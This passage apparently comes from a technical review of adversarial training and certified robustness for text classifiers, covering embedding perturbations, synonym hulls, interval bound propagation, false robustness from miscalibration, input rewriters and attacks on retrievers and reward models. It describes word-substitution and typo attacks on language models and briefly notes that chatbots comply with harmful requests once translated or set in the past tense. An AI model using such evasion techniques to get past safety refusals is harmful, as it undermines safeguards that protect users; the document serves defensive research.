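The loss $L$ depends on the correct label, so all these methods need labelled texts. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues adapted from images, replaces the label with the model's own prediction on the unaltered text. It looks for the shift that changes this prediction the most, and trains the model to change it less. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction $p$ on the original embeddings and the prediction $q$ on the shifted ones:

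$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 before the shift and 0.80 after it, the divergence is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.20), or about 0.09. The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree.

With no shift, the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction in which to start the search. The method therefore makes a tiny random shift, computes the gradient there, and takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction of that gradient.

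The long-review dataset has 25,000 labelled training reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. Virtual adversarial training on both lowered the error rate to 5.91%, compared with 6.78% for random noise on the same texts. On short reviews, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. That dataset has only 9,596 labelled training sentences, and Miyato and colleagues added millions of unlabelled ones. They suspect that the unlabelled texts dominated training, so the model learned to give stable answers at the expense of correct ones.

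A one-parameter example shows how this can happen. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, consider a model that predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$. Penalising the change in its prediction when the input changes by $\delta$ adds $(\theta(x+\delta) - \theta x)^2 = \theta^2\delta^2$ to the loss. That term is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where the model ignores its input, so only the ordinary loss on labelled examples pulls $\theta$ away from zero.

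### What the ball contains and what it misses

Miyato and colleagues did not present their method as a defence, noting that a shifted embedding corresponds to no word and that an attacker presumably cannot reach the embeddings. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, describe their embedding attacker as strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no edit can. But some edits fall outside the ball of allowed perturbations, so the embedding attacker is not strictly stronger.

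In the earlier two-coordinate example, $g = (3, -4)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If a synonym's embedding differs from the original word's by (0.1, 0.3), the displacement has length 0.32, so the synonym lies inside the ball. The linear formula predicts that it changes the loss by 3 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.9, making the text easier to classify. A typo that shifts the embedding by (2, −1) moves it a distance of 2.24, far outside the ball. The formula predicts that the typo increases the loss by 10, but it is unreliable at that distance. Training uses the shift (0.3, −0.4), which differs from both and probably doesn't produce the embedding of any word.

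Real typos fit this picture even less well, because they can split a word into several tokens, as "natuee" does, and shifting a single vector cannot turn one token into two. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) plotted sentence embeddings in two dimensions in *Small Data, Big Noise*, a study mainly about fine-tuning with few trainable parameters. Most word-level edits fell within the region around the original sentence, but many character-level edits fell outside it.

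A larger ball would cover more edits, but it would also contain words with the opposite meaning. In the ordinarily trained network of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", closer than "excellent", as measured by the angle between the vectors. "Good" and "bad" are adjectives that appear in the same places in sentences, and pretraining had rewarded the network for predicting such patterns. A ball around "good" large enough to include "excellent" could therefore also include "bad", and the method would train the model to treat both as praise. After adversarial training, "bad" fell to nineteenth place.

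Embedding-space training can still help against real edits by making the model less sensitive to perturbations in general. But low loss throughout the ball does not guarantee low loss on a typo whose embeddings fall outside it, so measuring the protection gained in practice requires attacks on text.

### Hulls of synonyms

An early repair, in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), kept the ball but steered each shift towards the embeddings of neighbouring words. Later methods replaced the ball. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, used the convex hull of a word and its synonyms, meaning every weighted average of their embeddings:

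$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

The hull is the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. For a word with two synonyms, it is a triangle with the three embeddings at its corners.

Suppose the word in the example has a second synonym, displaced by (0.4, 0.1). The table compares the ball with two regions built from the synonyms: the hull and the smallest rectangular box that contains all three words.

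| Region | Displacement with the highest predicted loss | Predicted increase | Is it a word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, ε = 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) | 2.5 | No |
| Box | (0.4, 0) | 1.2 | No |
| Hull | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.8 | Yes, the second synonym |

The linear formula reaches its maximum over a hull at a corner, and every corner is a real word. But the true loss is curved, so a search can end at a blend of several words. ASCC, the method of Dong and colleagues, discourages such blends by penalizing the entropy of the word weights, $-\sum_j w_j\log w_j$. The entropy is zero when one word has all the weight and 1.10 when three words share it equally. In one of their tests, the penalty raised accuracy under a synonym attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. ASCC also computes the weights with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, so the search stays inside the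 hull without projection.

Dong and colleagues tested the three regions by training a recurrent network on long film reviews and attacking it with a genetic algorithm that substitutes synonyms. Accuracy under attack was 1.0% after ordinary training, 20.1% after training with the ball, 64.7% with the box and 79.0% with the hull. The test favors the box and the hull because the attacker and the defender use the same substitutions.

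Part of the gain comes from changes to the embeddings. The shifted vector is an average of several words' embeddings, so each update adjusts all of those embeddings together. When Dong and colleagues initialised an ordinary network with the resulting embeddings, its accuracy under attack rose to 73.4% with no other defence.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had already used hulls in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*. Their method, DNE, works with networks as large as BERT. During training, DNE picks a random point in each word's hull, then moves it along the gradient to raise the loss. At test time, it classifies several randomly blended copies of a text and averages the predictions. An attacker may already have replaced words in that text, and a replacement's synonyms can differ from those of the original word. DNE therefore trains on a larger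 hull that also includes synonyms of synonyms, with less weight on the more distant words.

Both methods need a list of synonyms before training starts. Wang and Lin object that a defender may not know which substitutes an attacker will use. A hull of correctly spelt synonyms excludes typos, as the ball does.

### From gradients back to tokens

*Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness* (Zhao and Mao, 2023) uses the gradient to choose real tokens, without a list of synonyms. Its method, GenerAT, runs the classifier alongside a smaller encoder that fills in hidden tokens, and the two share one set of embeddings. GenerAT processes each batch of texts as follows.

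1. The classifier processes the original text and computes the gradient of its loss at the embeddings.
2. The method hides some of the tokens and shifts the embeddings of the resulting text along this gradient.
3. The second encoder fills the gaps. Because of the shift, its choices lean towards tokens that raise the classifier's loss.
4. The classifier trains on both the original text and the new one.

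Step 4 combines three losses. The first is the usual loss on the original text, and the second penalises differences between the predictions on the original and altered texts. The third, perturbed-token detection, trains the classifier to predict whether each token is original or a replacement. This gives the model a training signal for every token, rather than just one label for the whole text. DeBERTa-v3, the encoder on which Zhao and Mao built their classifier, was similarly pretrained to detect replaced tokens.

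GenerAT averaged 80.1% accuracy on five tasks from the Adversarial GLUE benchmark, which includes typos and sentence-level changes as well as word substitutions. The best earlier training method averaged 45.7%. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the training, because Zhao and Mao took the earlier results from other papers, and most earlier defences focused on models such as BERT. GenerAT uses DeBERTa-v3, which Zhao and Mao argue is more robust because of its pretraining. The method also doesn't separately check that replacements preserve meaning. If the second encoder replaces "good" with "bad", the penalty on differing predictions trains the classifier to ignore the change.

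### Bounding the loss over every substitution

All the methods above train on the damaging inputs they find, but a worse one may exist. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead calculates an upper bound on the loss over a whole set of substitutions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) brought IBP from images to text.

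For word substitutions, IBP starts from the box. In the running example, put the original word at (1, 1), which places the synonyms at (1.1, 1.3) and (1.4, 1.1). The first coordinate then lies between 1 and 1.4, and the second between 1 and 1.3. The next step passes these intervals through the network, one layer at a time. Take a unit that computes

$$z = 2e_1 - e_2 - 1.$$

It is largest when $e_1$ is as high as possible and $e_2$ as low as possible, because $e_2$ has a negative weight. This gives 2 × 1.4 − 1 − 1 = 0.8. The opposite choice gives 2 × 1 − 1.3 − 1 = −0.3, so $z$ lies in [−0.3, 0.8]. In general, a unit with weights $a$ and bias $b$, whose inputs have interval midpoints $c$ and half-widths $w$, produces the interval

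$$a\cdot c + b \;\pm\; |a|\cdot w,$$

where $|a|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Here this is 0.25 ± 0.55, the same result.

Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP can apply it to just the two ends of the interval, turning [−0.3, 0.8] into [0, 0.8]. At the output, IBP gives an interval for the score of each label. If the lower end of the correct label's interval is above the upper end of every other label's, no permitted substitution can change the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which this holds.

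IBP can also guide training. Jia and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the IBP upper limit, and gradually widened the boxes from a single point to full size. They also let the network learn a transformation of the word vectors, so that synonyms would fit into tighter boxes. This made training two to four times slower.

The attacker could replace any number of words in a long film review, each with one of up to eight similar words, so the median review had 10³¹ permitted versions. The table shows the results, in per cent, for a convolutional network, which processes text in short overlapping windows.

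| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Four random versions of each text added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IBP | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The first column overstates true robustness because an attack can miss damaging versions, and the second understates it because the intervals are wider than necessary. For the IBP model, the true value must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Jia and colleagues certified a robust accuracy of 72.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on the reviews and from 83% to 79% on the sentence pairs.

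Giving all interchangeable words the same embedding would be a simpler way to get a guarantee, but Jia and colleagues found that it would destroy too much information. Chains of similar words connected 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so all of these words would share one embedding.

Huang and colleagues also applied IBP to typos, allowing up to three characters in a sentence to change to neighbouring keys. A box would include the case where every character changes at once, so they started from a tighter region, built from all the versions with a single typo and expanded to cover three. Because the sentences were short, they could check their results by testing every version, up to 1.4 million per sentence. A network adversarially trained with HotFlip had 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip attacks, but only 25.8% under the exhaustive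 test. One typo that HotFlip had missed, "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times", switched the predicted label from negative to positive. The network trained with IBP had 73.1% accuracy under the exhaustive test. Its clean accuracy was 74.2%, about five points below that of the adversarially trained network.

The advantage was much smaller for synonyms, at 76.5% against 74.6%. Each sentence had at most 5,136 permitted versions in that case, so an attack was less likely to miss the worst one.

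### Where the guarantee ends

A certificate covers only the listed substitutions. If the list contains eight neighbours for each word, an attacker can use a ninth, misspell the word or insert a phrase. Jia and colleagues say that IBP could in principle handle typos, and they leave inserted and deleted words to future work. The certificate also depends on the quality of the list. If "baffling" is listed as a substitute for "riveting", the model can be certified only if its prediction stays the same when "baffling" replaces "riveting".

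Large models pose a separate problem because the intervals widen from layer to layer. In the running example, call the unit above, after its ReLU, $h_1$, and add a second unit, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_1 + e_2 - 2)$, which lies in [0, 0.7]. Let the score for the correct label be $0.5 + h_2 - h_1$, with any positive score giving the right answer. The three words score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, so the classifier is right for all of them. But IBP combines the lowest $h_2$ with the highest $h_1$ and gets a minimum of 0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.3, so it cannot certify the text. That minimum is impossible because it requires $e_1$ to be 1 in one unit and 1.4 in the other. The error arises because IBP bounds each unit separately, without accounting for their shared input, and it accumulates with every further layer.

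Training can shrink the intervals, but the successes so far come from small networks. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that when IBP was tried on BERT, the intervals grew exponentially with depth and became too wide to be useful. Altinisik and colleagues add that IBP requires changes to a model's structure, which makes it hard to apply to a pretrained model. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) also describes IBP as unsuitable for models that read characters or word fragments. The results of Huang and colleagues show that this claim is too broad for characters, but fragments are a real obstacle because a substitute may take up more tokens than the original word, and the simple box assumes that the number stays the same.

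Randomised smoothing avoids these problems by using only the network's outputs. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, takes the most common answer, and uses statistics to bound how far any permitted substitution could change the vote. This works with a network of any depth, but the noise can reduce accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that one such method, SAFER, gained some robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. Every prediction also takes many passes through the network, which requires considerable computation for a large model.

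## What adversarial fine-tuning has achieved on encoder classifiers

Papers that propose a training method usually choose their own models, datasets and attacks, which makes their results hard to compare. Two studies instead ran several methods on the same encoders. In both, adversarial training usually made the classifier somewhat harder to fool, but attacks still turned a large share of its correct answers into wrong ones.

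### Altered text or altered embeddings

Altinisik and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2022, using a small BERT and the short and long film reviews. They trained one model normally and seven on altered inputs. Two of the seven used reviews reworded without an attack, either by translating the text into another language and back or by hiding words and having a language model fill the gaps. Three used word substitutions from attacks: A2T, the A2T variant that takes its substitutes from BERT, and BERT-ATTACK. The last two used shifted embeddings, one with PGD and the other with a smoothing penalty like the one in virtual adversarial training.

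Altinisik and colleagues then attacked all eight models with four word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler and A2T. The table gives the average attack success rate (%), the clean accuracy (%), and the training time on the long reviews.

| Training | Attack success, short | Attack success, long | Clean accuracy, short | Clean accuracy, long | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.8 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 79 |
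| Refilled gaps | 60.3 | 61.0 | 85.2 | 93.5 | 113 |
| Back-translation | 56.5 | 41.6 | 85.0 | 93.4 | 211 |
| A2T | 56.1 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 92.6 | 1,601 |
| A2T with BERT's substitutes | 57.2 | 49.2 | 83.9 | 92.7 | 1,494 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 56.1 | 52.6 | 84.6 | 92.6 | 1,495 |
| Smoothing penalty | 61.5 | 71.4 | 86.5 | 93.2 | 163 |
| PGD | 60.5 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 158 |

Training on altered text lowered the attack success rate on both datasets. Training on altered embeddings barely lowered it on short reviews and raised it on long ones, although one such method, PGD, gave the best clean accuracy on both. Back-translation, which doesn't use an attack, lowered the attack success rate most on the long reviews. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that this is because long texts are easier to reword well and in varied ways.

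The PGD results differed by attack, which the averages do not show. On short reviews, A2T succeeded against the PGD model 20.9% of the time, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary model and 27.6% for the model trained on A2T. TextFooler, however, succeeded more often against the PGD model than against the ordinary one (87.8% against 82.1%). This is probably because A2T's stricter constraints keep its substitutes closer to the original words, where training on small embedding shifts gives some protection. The shifts in this study were very small (at most 0.003 in length), and Altinisik and colleagues expect refined versions of the embedding methods to do better.

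### Eight defences on the same encoders

Wang and Lin tested more of these refined versions in January 2025. They fine-tuned base-size BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models on two sets of short film reviews (SST-2 and MR), a paraphrase-detection task (MRPC) and an inference task (SciTail). They attacked each full test set with both TextFooler and TextBugger, whereas many earlier studies had attacked only a small sample.

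Three of their eight defences, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, perturb embeddings. TAVAT is a variant of PGD that starts its search from noise specific to each token and shared across texts. The other five are regularisation methods, which change the training loss to limit the model's confidence and don't search for damaging inputs.

- Label smoothing replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with softer ones, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Wang and Lin also tested an adversarial variant.
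- Flooding-X keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level.
- Temperature scaling divides the model's output scores by a constant, here 10, before converting them into probabilities during training. Wang and Lin added a version that adjusts the constant for each text.

The table averages their results over the twelve combinations of model and dataset. All figures are percentages except the last column, which shows how many times longer RoBERTa took to train on SST-2.

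| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 1× |
| PGD | 90.4 | 17.2 | 27.9 | 6.3× |
| FreeLB | 90.9 | 17.6 | 28.8 | 2.6× |
| TAVAT | 90.9 | 19.2 | 30.5 | 4.2× |
| Flooding-X | 90.2 | 16.6 | 25.7 | 1.2× |
| Label smoothing | 90.7 | 22.0 | 33.4 | 1.1× |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 90.3 | 22.5 | 34.8 | 1.2× |
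| Temperature scaling | 90.4 | 47.1 | 50.6 | 1.1× |
| Temperature scaling, adjusted per text | 90.5 | 48.9 | 52.0 | 1.1× |

Embedding-space training gained only one to five points. On SST-2, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.59% to 8.73%, and DeBERTa's from 8.57% to 8.73%. On the other film-review dataset, it raised BERT's accuracy from 3.9% to 12.9% but lowered DeBERTa's from 9.9% to 5.4%. TAVAT was the most consistent of the three methods, beating ordinary training under TextFooler in eleven of the twelve combinations. FreeLB's best result was on paraphrase detection, where it raised BERT's accuracy from 2.3% to 11.5%.

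A larger and newer encoder did not change this. BGE-M3, which has 567 million parameters, scored 6.59% under TextFooler on SST-2 with ordinary training, 6.59% with PGD and 6.70% with TAVAT.

Label smoothing did better than any of the embedding methods with almost no extra computation. Temperature scaling tripled accuracy under TextFooler by changing one constant. Wang and Lin say it corrects the model's overconfidence, but there is good reason to think it mostly makes the model's weaknesses harder for the attack to find.

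### When a gain in robustness is false

TextFooler and similar attacks rely on changes in the classifier's probabilities. If those probabilities barely change, the search can fail even when many damaging substitutions exist.

With two labels, the probability of the higher-scoring one depends only on the gap $z$ between their scores and on the temperature $T$, which is normally 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

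During training at $T=1$, giving a label a probability of 0.95 requires a gap of 2.94 between scores. At $T=10$ it requires a gap of 29.4, so training pushes the scores much further apart. When the finished classifier runs at $T=1$ again, that gap produces a probability of about 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. If a substitution narrows the gap to 20, the attack is a third of the way to changing the answer, but the probability is still above 0.99999999. In 32-bit arithmetic, both probabilities round to exactly 1, so they don't distinguish this substitution from a useless one.

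A wider gap between scores can also protect the classifier, but only if the effect of each substitution does not grow in proportion. If training simply multiplies every score by ten, the same substitutions still change the answer.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated the problem without any retraining. They divided the scores of an ordinary DeBERTa classifier for short film reviews by a very small number. This makes the classifier extremely confident but changes no predictions, because the highest score stays the highest. Its accuracy under TextFooler nonetheless rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. TextFooler's ranking of the words now correlated only weakly with the original ranking, at 0.29 on average.

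Developers can cause the same effect by accident. Some training procedures rescale every gradient to a fixed length, and Raina and colleagues found that this alone raised DeBERTa's average confidence on clean text from 97.1% to 99.96%.

Their test for false robustness gives the attack its signal back.

1. Take some labelled texts that the model did not train on, and find the temperature at which the model's probabilities fit the labels best.
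2. Run the attack against a copy of the model that uses this temperature.
3. Give the altered texts to the original model and count its errors.

Changing the temperature does not reorder the labels, so the original also misclassifies any text that the copy misclassifies. The table shows DeBERTa's percentage accuracy under attack on the short reviews. The DeepWordBug attack edits characters.

| Training | TextFooler, before recalibration | TextFooler, after | DeepWordBug, after |
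|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary, with inflated confidence | 54.4 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
| PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.1 |
| FreeLB | 19.5 | 19.5 | 24.5 |
| PGD with rescaled gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 | 25.7 |
| Texts altered by DeepWordBug | 22.4 | 22.4 | 37.5 |
| Temperature of 200, with rescaled gradients | 56.6 | 26.8 | 35.2 |

The gains from plain PGD and FreeLB remain after recalibration, but they amount to about two points against TextFooler and four to six against DeepWordBug. Training on text altered by DeepWordBug protects much better against that attack and slightly better against TextFooler. Altinisik and colleagues also found that training on altered text gives more robustness.

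High-temperature training appeared to gain 39 points against TextFooler, but only about nine remained after recalibration. At a temperature of 10, the value Wang and Lin used, Raina and colleagues measured 23.2% accuracy under attack after recalibration. Wang and Lin report 47.8% for a base-size DeBERTa on the same dataset, and they don't describe recalibrating before their attacks. The two training procedures differ in other ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, most of the 31-point average gain in the benchmark is probably not real.

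Two other results support this reading. Wang and Lin also tested RoBERTa on multiple-choice questions about social situations, where TextFooler made only about 16 queries per question. An attack with so few options needs little guidance, and temperature scaling raised accuracy under attack only from 58.0% to 59.2%, while TAVAT reached 62.3%. Raina and colleagues found that the real benefit also depends on the dataset. On news articles, with 96,000 training texts, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%.

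The version that adjusts the temperature for each text is harder to judge. It adds half the prediction's entropy to a base temperature of 10. With two labels, the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain a consistent improvement.

Label smoothing needs the same check, because very low confidence can also make a model appear more robust than it is. When Raina and colleagues pushed all of DeBERTa's probabilities close to 50%, its accuracy under DeepWordBug appeared to rise from 20.1% to 32.2%. Fitting the temperature to labelled texts did not reveal the problem, but searching for the temperature that made the attack most effective lowered the figure to 22.0%. Label smoothing reduces confidence far less, so more of its gain may be real, but Raina and colleagues did not test it.

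### What a fair test needs

A query limit can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. In Wang and Lin's tests on SST-2, TextFooler needed an average of 90 queries against undefended BERT and 148 against BERT with temperature scaling. An evaluation that stopped every attack after 100 queries would count many attacks as failures that would have succeeded with slightly more queries. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) therefore set no query limit in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*. A limit makes sense when real attackers face one, but then the evaluation measures how long the classifier resists attack, and the limit should appear beside the result.

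*Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* points out that the drop in accuracy on altered texts means little without a limit on how much the text may change, and that there is no clear way to set this limit across different tasks. Comparing defences requires at least applying the same limits to all of them and checking that the altered texts keep their labels.

Testing a model on texts that fooled another model is not an adequate substitute for recalibration. Raina and colleagues attacked an ordinary DeBERTa with TextFooler and gave the altered texts to an overconfident one, which classified 52.5% correctly. When they recalibrated the overconfident model and attacked it directly, its accuracy was 18.4%. Results should also come from several training runs. For one method they tested, the apparent accuracy under a word-substitution attack averaged 50.6%, with a standard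 deviation of 21 points between runs.

### The cost in clean accuracy and computing time

Whether adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary text depends on the method. In the comparison by Altinisik and colleagues, training on word substitutions lowered that accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points on short reviews and by 0.8 to 0.9 on long ones. The loss was larger when models trained on short film reviews were tested on Yelp reviews. The ordinary model classified 87.1% of them correctly, while the three models trained on attacks classified 80.4% to 83.6% correctly.

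Altinisik and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to substitutions that change a sentence's meaning but keep its label. Back-translation takes the whole sentence into account, and the model trained on it scored 87.8% on Yelp. This explanation also fits the earlier result of Ivgi and Berant, who filtered their substitutes and lost no clean accuracy on long reviews. So at least part of the loss comes from wrong labels and is avoidable.

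PGD raised clean accuracy in the same comparison, by 1.3 points on the short reviews and 1.1 on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that PGD produces more specialised neurons, though their test of this, on models trained to label parts of speech, gives it only thin support. Of the 10 words that most strongly activated the adjective neurons in the PGD model, 6 were adjectives, compared with 2 of 15 in the ordinary model. But for past-tense verbs, the match fell from 5 of 5 in the ordinary model to none in the PGD model.

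The gain in clean accuracy is also less general than it first appeared. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, PGD raised BERT's clean accuracy on three of the four datasets and lowered DeBERTa's on all four. FreeLB and TAVAT each raised clean accuracy by about 0.4 points on average.

Clean accuracy and robustness can change in opposite directions even without adversarial training. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports results for BERT trained on one classification task before another. In one case, the extra task raised clean accuracy from 78.0% to 80.8% and accuracy under TextFooler from 26.0% to 29.0%, but lowered accuracy under A2T from 58.2% to 54.2%. Many of the gains from PGD and FreeLB are no larger than these changes, which is another reason to be cautious about a small improvement against a single attack.

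The differences in computing time are much larger. In Altinisik and colleagues' experiments on long reviews, training with A2T took about 27 hours, 20 times as long as ordinary training, while three-step PGD took twice as long. Wang and Lin found that five-step PGD took four to ten times as long as ordinary training, depending on the dataset, and FreeLB two to three times as long. Label smoothing added 10%, far less than the other defences, though its gain has yet to be confirmed.

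### Rewriting the text before classification

Another approach uses the computation to repair the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Gupta and colleagues built ATINTER, a rewriter that tries to undo any adversarial changes in each text before classification. It uses T5, a language model that turns one text into another.

They built the rewriter's training data by running TextFooler on a BERT classifier's training texts and keeping every intermediate version. If an attack replaced three words in turn, the rewriter learned to restore the original from the versions with one, two and three replacements. It also learned to return unaltered texts unchanged.

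The table compares the rewriter with adversarial training, using a BERT classifier on film reviews, news topics and an inference task. Gupta and colleagues report the share of initially correct answers that remain correct under attack. Multiplying that share by clean accuracy gives the accuracy under attack shown in the table, in per cent.

| Task | Clean: no defence | Clean: adversarial training | Clean: rewriter | TextFooler: no defence | TextFooler: adversarial training | TextFooler: rewriter |
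|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.4 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 22.1 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 17.8 |
| Inference | 83.5 | 80.8 | 83.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| News topics | 94.9 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 69.1 |

The rewriter performs best on every task and loses almost no clean accuracy. However, the adversarial training in this comparison follows a 2018 method that barely helps here, so the result does not show that rewriting beats adversarial training that repeats a strong attack throughout. The rewriter was also trained on TextFooler's output, and it helped less against most other attacks. On SST-2 it gave almost no protection against BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT.

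The same rewriter can protect several classifiers. The one trained for BERT on SST-2 raised the share of RoBERTa's correct answers that survived TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1%. It also raised the share for a news classifier from 18.2% to 30.8%, but added less than two points on the inference task.

Needing a second model for every prediction is a drawback. Classifying a text took 95 milliseconds with the rewriter, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier. Larger rewriters protect better. Across five attacks on SST-2, the average share of answers that survived rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one, which is nearly 30 times the size of the BERT classifier it protected.

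The rewriter could also produce false robustness that recalibration would not expose. If it reverses each substitution as the attack tries it, the classifier's probabilities do not change, so a greedy search cannot tell which substitutions to keep. An attack built to fool the rewriter and the classifier together might find changes that the rewriter fails to reverse. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the rewriter but did not test this.

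### Newer encoders

Most of these results come from models released between 2018 and 2021. ModernBERT, a 2024 encoder with an updated design, has revived interest in encoder classifiers, for instance to detect malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. But *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) found no earlier work that systematically compared modern encoders with decoder-based judges on adversarial safety classification.

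Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) directly tested adversarial training on ModernBERT in *Modeling the Attack*. Their classifier decides whether a person or a language model wrote a news article. They altered machine-written articles with typos, word changes, paraphrases and rearranged sentences, and added the results to the training data once. The classifier detected machine-written text well after simple edits, but not after sentences were rewritten. At a threshold where it misclassified 1% of human-written texts, it caught only 48.8% of machine-written texts when attacks rephrased whole sentences, even though it had trained on paraphrases.

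Teja and colleagues got better results by giving the classifier extra information. Their alternative converts each text to a standard form and measures how much it changed, for example by counting edited characters and comparing the two versions' meanings. Given these measurements along with the text, the classifier caught 82.6% under the same conditions. Both percentages are uncertain because the test set contains only about 109 human-written articles. At that size, a false-accusation rate of 1% corresponds to a single article, and one unusual text could shift the threshold considerably.

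## Protection against kinds of alteration not seen in training

A spammer who finds that a filter catches misspelt words can switch to lookalike characters or bury the message in harmless text, so adversarial training is much more useful if it also protects against alterations absent from training. In robustness transfer, training on one type of perturbation protects against another. Researchers often call this "generalisation", but they use the same word for three easier tests.

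| Test | What changes after training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New texts | Only the texts | Train on altered reviews, then attack other reviews in the same way |
| Stronger search | How thoroughly the attack searches the same alterations | Train on HotFlip's quick version, then attack with its beam search |
| New attack of the same type | Which alterations of that type the attack can use | Train on A2T's synonyms, then attack with TextFooler's |
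| New perturbation type | The type of alteration | Train on typos, then insert sentences |

New texts and stronger searches do not change the rules that define the perturbation set $S(x)$. A new attack of the same type uses a different set, which may overlap with $S(x)$, and a new type of perturbation uses a set that shares almost no members with $S(x)$. The min-max objective does not limit the loss outside $S(x)$, so any protection there is a by-product of training.

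Adversarial training can fail even against a new attack of the same type, as it did when a model trained on A2T faced TextFooler on short reviews. Similarly, chatbots may refuse a harmful request but comply once someone translates it or puts it in the past tense.

### Three models that score text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran the broadest test of robustness transfer in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They studied three models that give each text a score instead of a label.

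- The retriever is a search model built on base-size BERT. It turns the query and each passage into separate vectors and scores a passage by the cosine similarity between them. It searches 8.8 million passages.
- The reranker is a Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters. It reads the query and a passage together, and re-orders the retriever's top 100 results.
- The reward model is a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. It scores a chatbot's answer to a prompt, and developers use such scores to train chatbots.

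Qwen3 and Llama are decoders, but Tamber and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Errors are as clear-cut as in classification, because an error means that an irrelevant passage scores higher than a relevant one, or a bad answer higher than a good one.

Three of the attacks edit an irrelevant passage, or an answer labelled worse than another in the test data, to make it rank first. "Simple edits" insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words. HotFlip uses gradients to swap tokens. Gap-filling swaps hide a word and replace it with one that ModernBERT proposes. All three use a beam search that keeps 16 versions of the text, tries 16 changes to each, and runs for up to 512 steps.

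The other two attacks insert text. The first adds an unrelated sentence to a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all, since irrelevant material shouldn't make a text better. The second, which has no equivalent for the reward model, adds the search query to an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage then ranks first.

### How the models trained

For simple edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues made one altered version $x'$ of each training text $x$, using a single change. They then added a penalty to the usual loss:

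$$L_{\text{total}} = L + w\,\big[\max(0,\; s(x') - s(x))\big]^2,$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 0.4 and the altered version 0.6, the penalty is $0.04w$. If the altered version scores 0.3, there is no penalty. For inserted queries, the penalty applies when an irrelevant passage containing the query outscores a relevant one.

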